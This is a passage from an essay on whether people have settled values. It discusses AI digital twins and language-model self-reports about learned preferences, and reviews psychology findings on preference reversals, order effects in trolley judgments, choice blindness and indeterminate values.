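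The third premise would be doubtful even for a perfect predictor. Suppose the woman's husband could predict her verdict on every case. He would know a great deal about her values, but he wouldn't necessarily share them, and he might think she was wrong about half the cases. One could reply that the husband has verdicts of his own, whereas the twin only answers as she would. This reply works better for a fine-tuned model, whose internal settings have changed, than for a prompted one, which goes back to its generic answers if the researcher deletes the information about her.

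What the premise requires also depends on what values are. If they are dispositions to choose, a machine that would choose as she would in every situation has her values by definition. A twin that only answers questions does not meet even this standard, because what people say about a hypothetical case can differ from what they do, as the experiment with the mice showed. If having values involves caring about things, or feeling certain emotions and thinking them appropriate, matching her answers is not enough.

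A more modest conclusion survives these objections: a twin that matched all her answers would contain a lot of information about her values.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Annoni and colleagues object to calling these models twins. They distinguish three meanings of the word. In the weakest sense, the model's output closely resembles the person's. In a stronger sense, the model also has access to the information that makes up her life and acts as one coherent agent. In the strongest sense, it also has experiences like hers. They argue that present models aren't twins even in the weakest sense, because personal data is patchy, models sometimes invent facts, and a trained model stays fixed while the person keeps changing.

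They also think that a twin should give the right answers for the right reasons. Their example is a model of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who loved taking photographs. The model might correctly predict this because many people of his background like photography, when the real explanation might be his many trips to photograph Venice. Its prediction would then not be based on anything particular to him.

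Defenders of twins can reasonably reject some of these demands. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) accepts that every twin leaves things out, and holds that it only needs to be close enough to be useful. A model that helps a woman describe her moral values doesn't need to have experiences or know where she goes on holiday. The demand about reasons is harder to reject, because the wrong reasons eventually produce wrong answers. If a twin bases its prediction that the woman won't push the man on what most people would do, it will go wrong as soon as her reasons lead her to disagree with them, perhaps in Thomson's loop case.

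Some evidence suggests that models reach human-like answers in a different way than people do. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that models can judge much as people do while attributing different motives. Zhang and Ma found a comparable mismatch in a personality test. The twins' answers mostly fell into recognisable groups such as extraversion and openness, but for more than half of the questions, the link between the answer and the trait was significantly stronger or weaker than in the human data.

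### When the person disagrees with her twin

A person who uses a twin to learn about herself will sometimes think the twin is wrong. Lang discusses a lapsed vegetarian who asks her personal adviser whether to eat the meat that a generous host has offered. The adviser reminds her that she aspires to avoid meat, and she replies that she doesn't recognise herself in that description. The adviser may have been wrong about her from the start, she may have changed her mind since, or she may still hold the value and be disowning it because the food smells good.

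Lang's Anchoring Problem arises when a person disagrees with an adviser that models her values. If the adviser insists on the values it first recorded, it will hold her to values she may have given up. If it accepts whatever she says now, it will help her make excuses. Lang suggests that "I never thought that" indicates a bad model and "I no longer think that" indicates a real change, but only if she is honest and knows herself fairly well. Someone who is unsure of her values can't be sure she knows herself that well.

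The technology makes anchoring more likely because a fine-tuned model learns from what a person wrote before its training ended, and most people have written more about their old views than about those they adopted last month. Updating the data would help only if the model responded to the passage of time. Zhang and Ma tested this with data from the pandemic and found that giving digital twins the date and information about events at the time did little to improve their predictions.

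Lang's remedy is for the adviser and the user to reason together. Each has to give reasons when challenged, and a sudden, large and unexplained change of values needs more support than a small one. The adviser can't veto a change but can ask for an explanation. This seems right for the vegetarian, but it could go badly for someone like Huckleberry Finn, whose attachment to Jim is stronger than any argument he could give for it. An adviser that asked Huck to justify himself might talk him into turning Jim in. Lang cites Huck as a reason for an adviser to support the values a person endorses by default, but not always.

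Pressure in the other direction is possible too. Giubilini and colleagues worry that a user might lose confidence in her ability to describe herself. They imagine an environmentalist who learns from iSAGE that she has not lived up to her ideals, and gives up on the cause. The system's description would then look more accurate than it was when she first read it. To find out whether twins reveal people's values or help to create them, researchers could record people's judgements, show only half of them their twin's description, and test whether that half's judgements then move towards it.

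### Getting a description out of a model

Even an excellent twin would not by itself make the woman's values clear to her, because the information about her would be spread over a long prompt or billions of internal numbers. A researcher could extract a description of her values by putting 10,000 cases to the twin overnight and fitting weights to its answers, as in the earlier example with the woman's own answers.

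This would nearly eliminate the random error in the weights, but not the twin's mistakes. Suppose causing a death counts −2 for the woman and −1 for the generic model, and her twin falls halfway between them. The researcher would get a very precise figure of −1.5. He would have no sign that it was wrong unless he checked it against the woman's own answers.

Another way is to ask the model what it is doing. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate such answers are. They randomly generated decision weights for 100 characters, each of whom chose between options of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in ceiling height, floor area and three other features, and he was as likely to be given a preference for low ceilings as for high ones. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character,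 without showing the models the weights.

The models learned the preferences well. The weights that best explained their new choices correlated with the invented ones at 0.84 and 0.87. The researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each feature, using separate sessions so that the models couldn't consult their own choices. The reported weights correlated with those behind the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from versions that had not learned the preferences correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result.

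Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest figure they cite for people, about 0.80. The training also improved reports about characters whose preferences the models had never learned from examples and had to guess. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, but researchers could train a twin to report accurately on invented characters and then ask it about the woman.

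Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Learning to choose in a certain way may also have made the models tend to describe themselves that way, without introspection. The difference matters little to someone who just wants an accurate description.

Newer models may be better at this. *Worth the Weight* asked models and 436 people to choose between homes and then report how much each of six features had mattered. GPT-4o's reports were less accurate than people's, but those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the experiment with invented characters, because a model that chooses homes in a conventional way could report fairly well how much each feature mattered by describing what most people look for.

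A twin's report also describes the twin, so errors in copying the person add to errors in the report. If GPT-4o's mistakes in learning the weights were unrelated to its mistakes in reporting them, its reports would have correlated with the invented weights at about 0.84 × 0.54, or 0.45. The invented characters were easy to learn from because they followed their weights without exception. The woman on the footbridge isn't that consistent, and nobody can give her twin a complete list of the features she responds to.

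The obvious next experiment is to invent a character who objects to using a death as a means, fine-tune a model on the character's verdicts, and ask the model to explain them without mentioning that principle in the question. The trolley studies showed that people usually fail to state the principle behind such verdicts. A language model has been trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, so it might state the principle more easily. It might also give the textbook principle when something else produced its verdicts, and the explanation would sound just as good. The woman could still treat the explanation as a guess about her own values and test it on new cases.

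## Whether there is a settled fact about what a person values

Testing a description of someone's values on new cases works only if her answers have a common source that lasts from one test to the next. If her answers depend on the wording of the question, or on what she was thinking about a minute earlier, there may be no accurate description to find.

1. A value is a standing state of a person that explains her judgements.
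2. People's judgements shift with the order of the questions, their wording, and false information about what they said before.
3. Judgements that shift in this way come from the circumstances of the question, not from a standing state.
4. Where no standing state explains a person's judgements, there is no fact about what she values, and so nothing for her to be uncertain about.

The second premise has good evidence behind it, but the third is much harder to establish.

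### Bets that people prefer but price lower

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. In their first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

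Someone who values the safe bet more than the long shot should choose it and also ask a higher price for it. But 73 per cent of the students asked a higher price for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Random slips would produce some mismatches. Suppose a student really prefers the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes reports the opposite by mistake when choosing or pricing. If a and d are the shares of answers that match (top left and bottom right), and b and c are the shares that don't, then

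p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The figures in the table give about 0.29 on the right-hand side. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is a half, so slips alone can't fit the data exactly. Even if p is a half and the excess is due to chance, slips should make the two kinds of mismatch equally common, but one was nearly 14 times as common as the other.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. To choose, they compare the bets feature by feature. In a second experiment, the size of the possible loss affected only people's choices, and the size of the prize affected only their prices. The reversals also appeared when 14 students played for real money, after careful instructions and reminders of their earlier answers.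 *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino.

The researchers tried to talk 11 of the 14 students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after hearing about a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave a person poorer. Two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one of them, who preferred the safe bet but had priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. The interviewer sold him the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet, and bought the safe bet from him for 401. He was left with neither bet and 149 fewer points. He saw the problem at once, but didn't think the long shot was worth only 399 points to him, and said that if he lowered its price, it would be "just to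 make myself look rational."

If this student has a single ranking of the two bets, he misreported it in one of his answers, and we can't tell which from what he said. Psychologists call preferences "constructed" when people work them out in response to a question instead of recalling an answer they already have, so different questions can lead to different preferences.

### Trolley cases in a different order

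Studies of students' bets may not show how experts make moral judgments. The expertise defence, described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, holds that results about lay people's intuitions may not apply to trained philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested this by giving philosophers and others pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also seemed to affect their principles. Of the philosophers who judged pushing a man off a footbridge before judging the switch case, 46 per cent later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62 per cent of those who judged the switch case first.

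Their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), involved 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated throwing the switch, and either pushing a man or dropping him through a trapdoor, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

| Average rating | When the case came first | When it came second |
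|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Throwing the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People judged switching one point more harshly if they had just judged one of the other cases. As a result, 45 per cent gave pushing and switching the same rating when pushing came first, but only 24 per cent did when switching came first. So at least 21 per cent of people would have changed whether they rated the two as equally bad if the cases had come in the other order.

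Philosophers did no better than the comparison group. Half of the participants were told to consider other versions of the case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering, but this didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among the 40 per cent of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem. Wording also changed philosophers' answers. In a problem like Tversky and Kahneman's about a deadly disease, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, and 32 per cent when they mentioned lives saved.

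The effect on principles is less certain, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find it when they tested for it again. This time 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed double effect when the switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second. But 60 per cent of non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the push, compared with 50 per cent after the trapdoor. The doctrine treats the push and the trapdoor alike, so some people may have used it to explain what was really a reaction to physical contact.

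The woman's friend happened to ask about the switch before the footbridge. If the friend had asked about the footbridge first, the woman would probably still have refused to push, but she might also have hesitated over the switch. She would then have wondered why she wasn't a utilitarian rather than why she treated the two cases differently.

### Arguing for the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test whether people notice when their recorded moral opinions are reversed. Participants filled in a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. When they turned back to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had come away from the page, leaving their marks beside statements with the opposite meaning. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, a failure the researchers call choice blindness.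 Many confabulated, giving coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

False answers can also have a lasting influence on people's views. In the first experiment in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people gave their views on political issues, and the researchers secretly altered some of their answers. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their views had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for the altered answers than among those who had only confirmed them. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

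Answers to moral questions also vary when nobody interferes. When Boerstler and colleagues repeated controversial kidney cases, people changed their answers roughly 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and Keswani and colleagues later found similar rates. People were less consistent about cases they found difficult or took a long time to answer.

### Chater's flat mind

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), Nick Chater, one of the psychologists behind resource-rational contractualism, argues from findings of this kind that people improvise their thoughts, motives and judgements from moment to moment, and improvise their explanations for them as well. On this radical view, there are unconscious brain processes but no store of beliefs and values for people to report.

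Chater compares people with characters in novels. At the end of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, Anna throws herself under a train. Readers can argue about whether she really wanted to die, but there is no fact about it beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks that a real Anna who survived could only have produced another interpretation of her motive, although most people assume she could have looked inside herself and reported the true one.

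On this view, researchers could extract the machinery behind someone's values, as Sotala hopes, and find a mechanism for improvising verdicts but no values. The woman on the footbridge might have followed no rule at all, and she or her friend might have afterwards made up the rule against using people.

But Chater thinks people improvise by drawing on memories of what they thought and did before, so each person develops habits and a recognisable character, as a tradition does. If the woman improvises a refusal every time somebody asks her to push, she has a lasting disposition to refuse. The account that defines values by choices counts that disposition as one of her values, however she produces it. Chater's view therefore gives more reason to doubt that she has a rule stored somewhere in her mind than to doubt that she objects to pushing people off bridges.

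### What the shifts leave in place

Most judgements depend on both circumstances and standing states, though the sceptic's third premise treats the two as competing explanations. Similarly, bathroom scales that read two kilos light on a carpet still respond to weight. The order in which philosophers and their colleagues read the cases changed how much worse they rated pushing than switching. But they rated pushing worse on average in either order, and only 2 per cent of participants judged the switch more harshly than the case they saw with it.

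A small influence can also have a large effect when a case is close. Suppose that, in the noisy-choice formula, asking questions in a certain order lowers the total for acting by 1. If the total was 4, the chance that the woman acts falls from 98 to 95 per cent. If it was 0.5, the chance falls from 62 to 38 per cent, which changes her usual answer. Someone with perfectly stable values would therefore look steady in clear cases and erratic in close ones. The kidney studies fit this pattern, since people wavered most over the cases they found difficult.

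The bets are a harder case for this reply. The two bets had similar average values, but the students didn't feel indifferent between them. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), they rated their preference for the safe bet at 3.10 when they later priced it lower and 3.06 when they didn't. Seventy per cent of them never asked more for the safe bet than for the long shot, so they had a fairly stable way of pricing as well as a way of choosing. Someone who described both could predict their answers well, but would be wrong to insist that a single ranking lay behind them.

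Choice blindness is also weaker evidence against settled values than it first appears. A new attitude that lasts for a week is itself a standing state, so the results of Strandberg and colleagues suggest that some of people's attitudes are easy to replace, not that they have none. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. When they accepted the others, they may have trusted a written record over their own memory, which is usually sensible. They may have been able to defend those answers because people who follow politics know arguments for both sides.

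Finally, values can change often and still be definite at any one time. Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, in *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, distinguish being unable to rank one's values now from ranking them differently later. They discuss a three-year-old girl whose cancer has returned, and whose parents must decide whether to put her through another stem-cell transplant. What seems right to the parents may change from day to day or hour to hour, although they have learned nothing new. It may be definite that on Monday they care more about sparing her pain, and on Tuesday more about a small chance of saving her. A description of their values would then have to specify the time, and even an accurate one wouldn't settle which day's values they should act on.

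So the argument fails to show that there are no settled facts about what people value. It is more convincing as a case that some particular questions have no settled answer, such as which of the two bets the student valued more.

### Under-defined and idealised values

Lukas Gloor takes this intermediate position in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last of a series of posts against moral realism. He calls a person's values under-defined if all the facts about her beliefs and psychology would not single out one set of values as hers. Values can be more or less under-defined, and this is often harmless. He thinks it becomes interesting when it leaves someone without guidance on questions that affect her everyday priorities.

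Under-defined values differ from Sotala's intrinsic uncertainty, though one person can have both. Dana really values both welfare and rights, but there may be no fact about how much welfare would justify violating a right.

Gloor thinks people can be wrong about morality in a way that matters to them, even if there are no moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. They can be wrong about their idealised values, which he describes as what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed. To make this idealisation more definite, he imagines a comfortable retreat where a person has as much time as she likes and a superintelligent adviser that tries to be neutral. She can also simulate copies of herself living different lives to find out, for instance, what she would value if she had read Peter Singer after LessWrong instead of before it.

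On this view, people can be morally uncertain even if moral realism is false, because they can be uncertain where such reflection would end. Descriptive uncertainty is different because it concerns what they value now. The woman on the footbridge could know exactly what she values today and have no idea what she would value after a century in the retreat.

The details of the retreat may affect the result. She may get lonely and bored if she reflects alone, or come to share her companions' values if she has company. The order in which she hears arguments may matter, as it did for the philosophers. Gloor also points out that some people devote themselves to a cause because they feel desperate about the state of the world, and a retreat where the outside world is paused would remove that feeling.

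Joe Carlsmith makes this objection in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). If different procedures would give a person different values, she needs a reason to treat one procedure as authoritative, and the procedures themselves can't provide that reason. In a passage that Gloor quotes, Carlsmith concludes that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now."

Gloor largely agrees. Someone who designs her own retreat must already judge what would distort her thinking, and if she is qualified to do that, she may be qualified to form some moral convictions without going. He compares morality with athletic fitness, where a marathon runner and a sprinter train for different bodies and neither has misunderstood what fitness is. But he thinks people who haven't yet understood the main moral positions should keep an open mind, because they may still make discoveries that change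 how they reason.

Carlsmith's objection is strong against the idea that everyone has one complete set of idealised values, but weaker when applied to one question at a time. Perhaps every procedure the woman would consider fair would lead her to condemn torture, but only some would lead her to think that adding happy people makes the world better. Her idealised values would then be settled about torture and under-defined about population. However, what she considers fair depends on her present attitudes, so her idealised values can't be completely independent of her present values.

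### Acting without an answer

A person may have to act even if her values leave a question open. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) considers what people should do when there is no fact about what they morally ought to do. In one of his examples, you said something at a party about voting for Mary as party president, and you have since learned that Fred's policies are much better. You remember exactly what you said, but the words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly too drunk to promise nor clearly sober enough. Even though you know all the facts, they don't settle whether you promised.

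Williams thinks comparisons between values can be indeterminate in the same way. Suppose you have a bag of goods to donate and must choose between a charity for the homeless and one for the arts. Even if you know how much good each would do with the money, there may be no fact about how much artistic activity among poor children is worth one more night of somebody sleeping rough.

He surveys several approaches without settling on one. Under his own approach, which he calls mind-making, an option is permissible as long as it is not definitely wrong, so you may vote for either candidate. But you have to make a judgement call about whether words like yours count as a promise, and apply it to similar cases in future, rather than pick arbitrarily as you might between two identical tins of soup.

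People who don't stick to their judgement calls can end up worse off by any standard. Suppose that on Monday a volunteer gives up one night's shelter to pay for two art lessons, and on Tuesday gives up three art lessons to pay for one night's shelter. If there is no correct exchange rate between shelter and art lessons, each decision may be permissible on its own, but together they leave one fewer art lesson and the same amount of shelter.

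Williams defends this approach by arguing that nobody can criticise your vote from a neutral position. Anyone who blames you for voting for Mary must assume that you didn't promise, and whether you promised is a question with no answer. He admits that such decisions should still leave people uneasy. Once you decide that you promised, you have to believe that voting for Fred would have been wrong and that you could easily have done it, since your way of deciding might just as well have gone the other way. A good person therefore avoids indeterminate options when she can. If she has promised a bower bird something blue, and has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork, she should bring the spoon.

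Sartre's student may have no definite rate at which he would trade his mother's comfort against the chance of a victory. If so, he is not overlooking anything when he fails to find one, and on Williams's approach he may either stay or go. But if he stays, he commits himself to giving his mother's comfort the same importance in similar cases, and that decision gives him at least a rough rate.

### Descriptions that change what they describe

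People can also change their values when they only mean to describe them. Derek Baker argues that this often happens with desires. A desire can be strong because it moves a person to act or because she feels it intensely, and one desire can be stronger than another in the first way but weaker in the second. Suppose a man with a free Saturday keeps drifting towards his walking boots but gets more excited when he thinks about a concert. There may be no fact about which he wants more. Baker thinks that when the man asks himself what he wants to do, his answer can partly determine which desire is stronger. If he answers "the concert", he will probably buy a ticket and stop thinking about the hills. But not every answer he could give would become true. If he said that he most wanted to do his tax return, he would be wrong.

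An answer that comes true in this way is not a sign of insight. The people who argued for political positions that researchers had falsely attributed to them moved towards those positions too. Suppose the woman on the footbridge accepts her friend's suggestion that she has a rule against using people, and her later judgements fit the rule. The suggestion may have been right all along, or it may have become right because she accepted it. The same doubt applies to Lawlor's Katherine, who takes the fact that her new conclusion lasts as a sign that she really wants a second child.

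Agnes Callard describes a slower way of acquiring values in *Aspiration* (2018). A student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, although it bores her now. Callard thinks the student is acting on reasons that she knows she only partly understands and hopes to understand better later. She can't be acting on a love of music that she doesn't have, but she isn't just after a good mark either. She can't acquire the value simply by deciding to, and she may try for years and fail.

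This student doesn't fully value classical music yet, but saying only that would be misleading. An accurate description of her also has to include what she is trying to value and how far she has got. Lang's lapsed vegetarian may be in the same position. She may aspire to avoid meat, as her adviser tells her, without yet valuing avoiding it, and she may be wrong to infer from her appetite that the aspiration is gone.

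Someone who asks what they value is deciding the answer, rather than discovering it, to the extent that a different answer would also have become true once they accepted it. If the woman told herself that she would happily push the man, she would probably be mistaken, and would discover this the next time she imagined doing it, because that part of her values is already settled. Suppose she instead asks whether throwing the switch is perfectly all right or a grave act that is only just justified. Her friend could have moved her towards either view by changing the order of the questions, and whichever view she adopts may shape what she says from then on, so she is at least partly deciding the answer.

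A person can check whether she is describing values she already had or forming new ones if she has a record of judgements she made before she had any theory about herself. The record is especially useful if it includes the same cases in different orders and wordings. A description of her values that fits those judgements was probably true before she thought of it. If it fits only what she has said since, she may have made it true by adopting it, and she should ask whether she wants to live by it.
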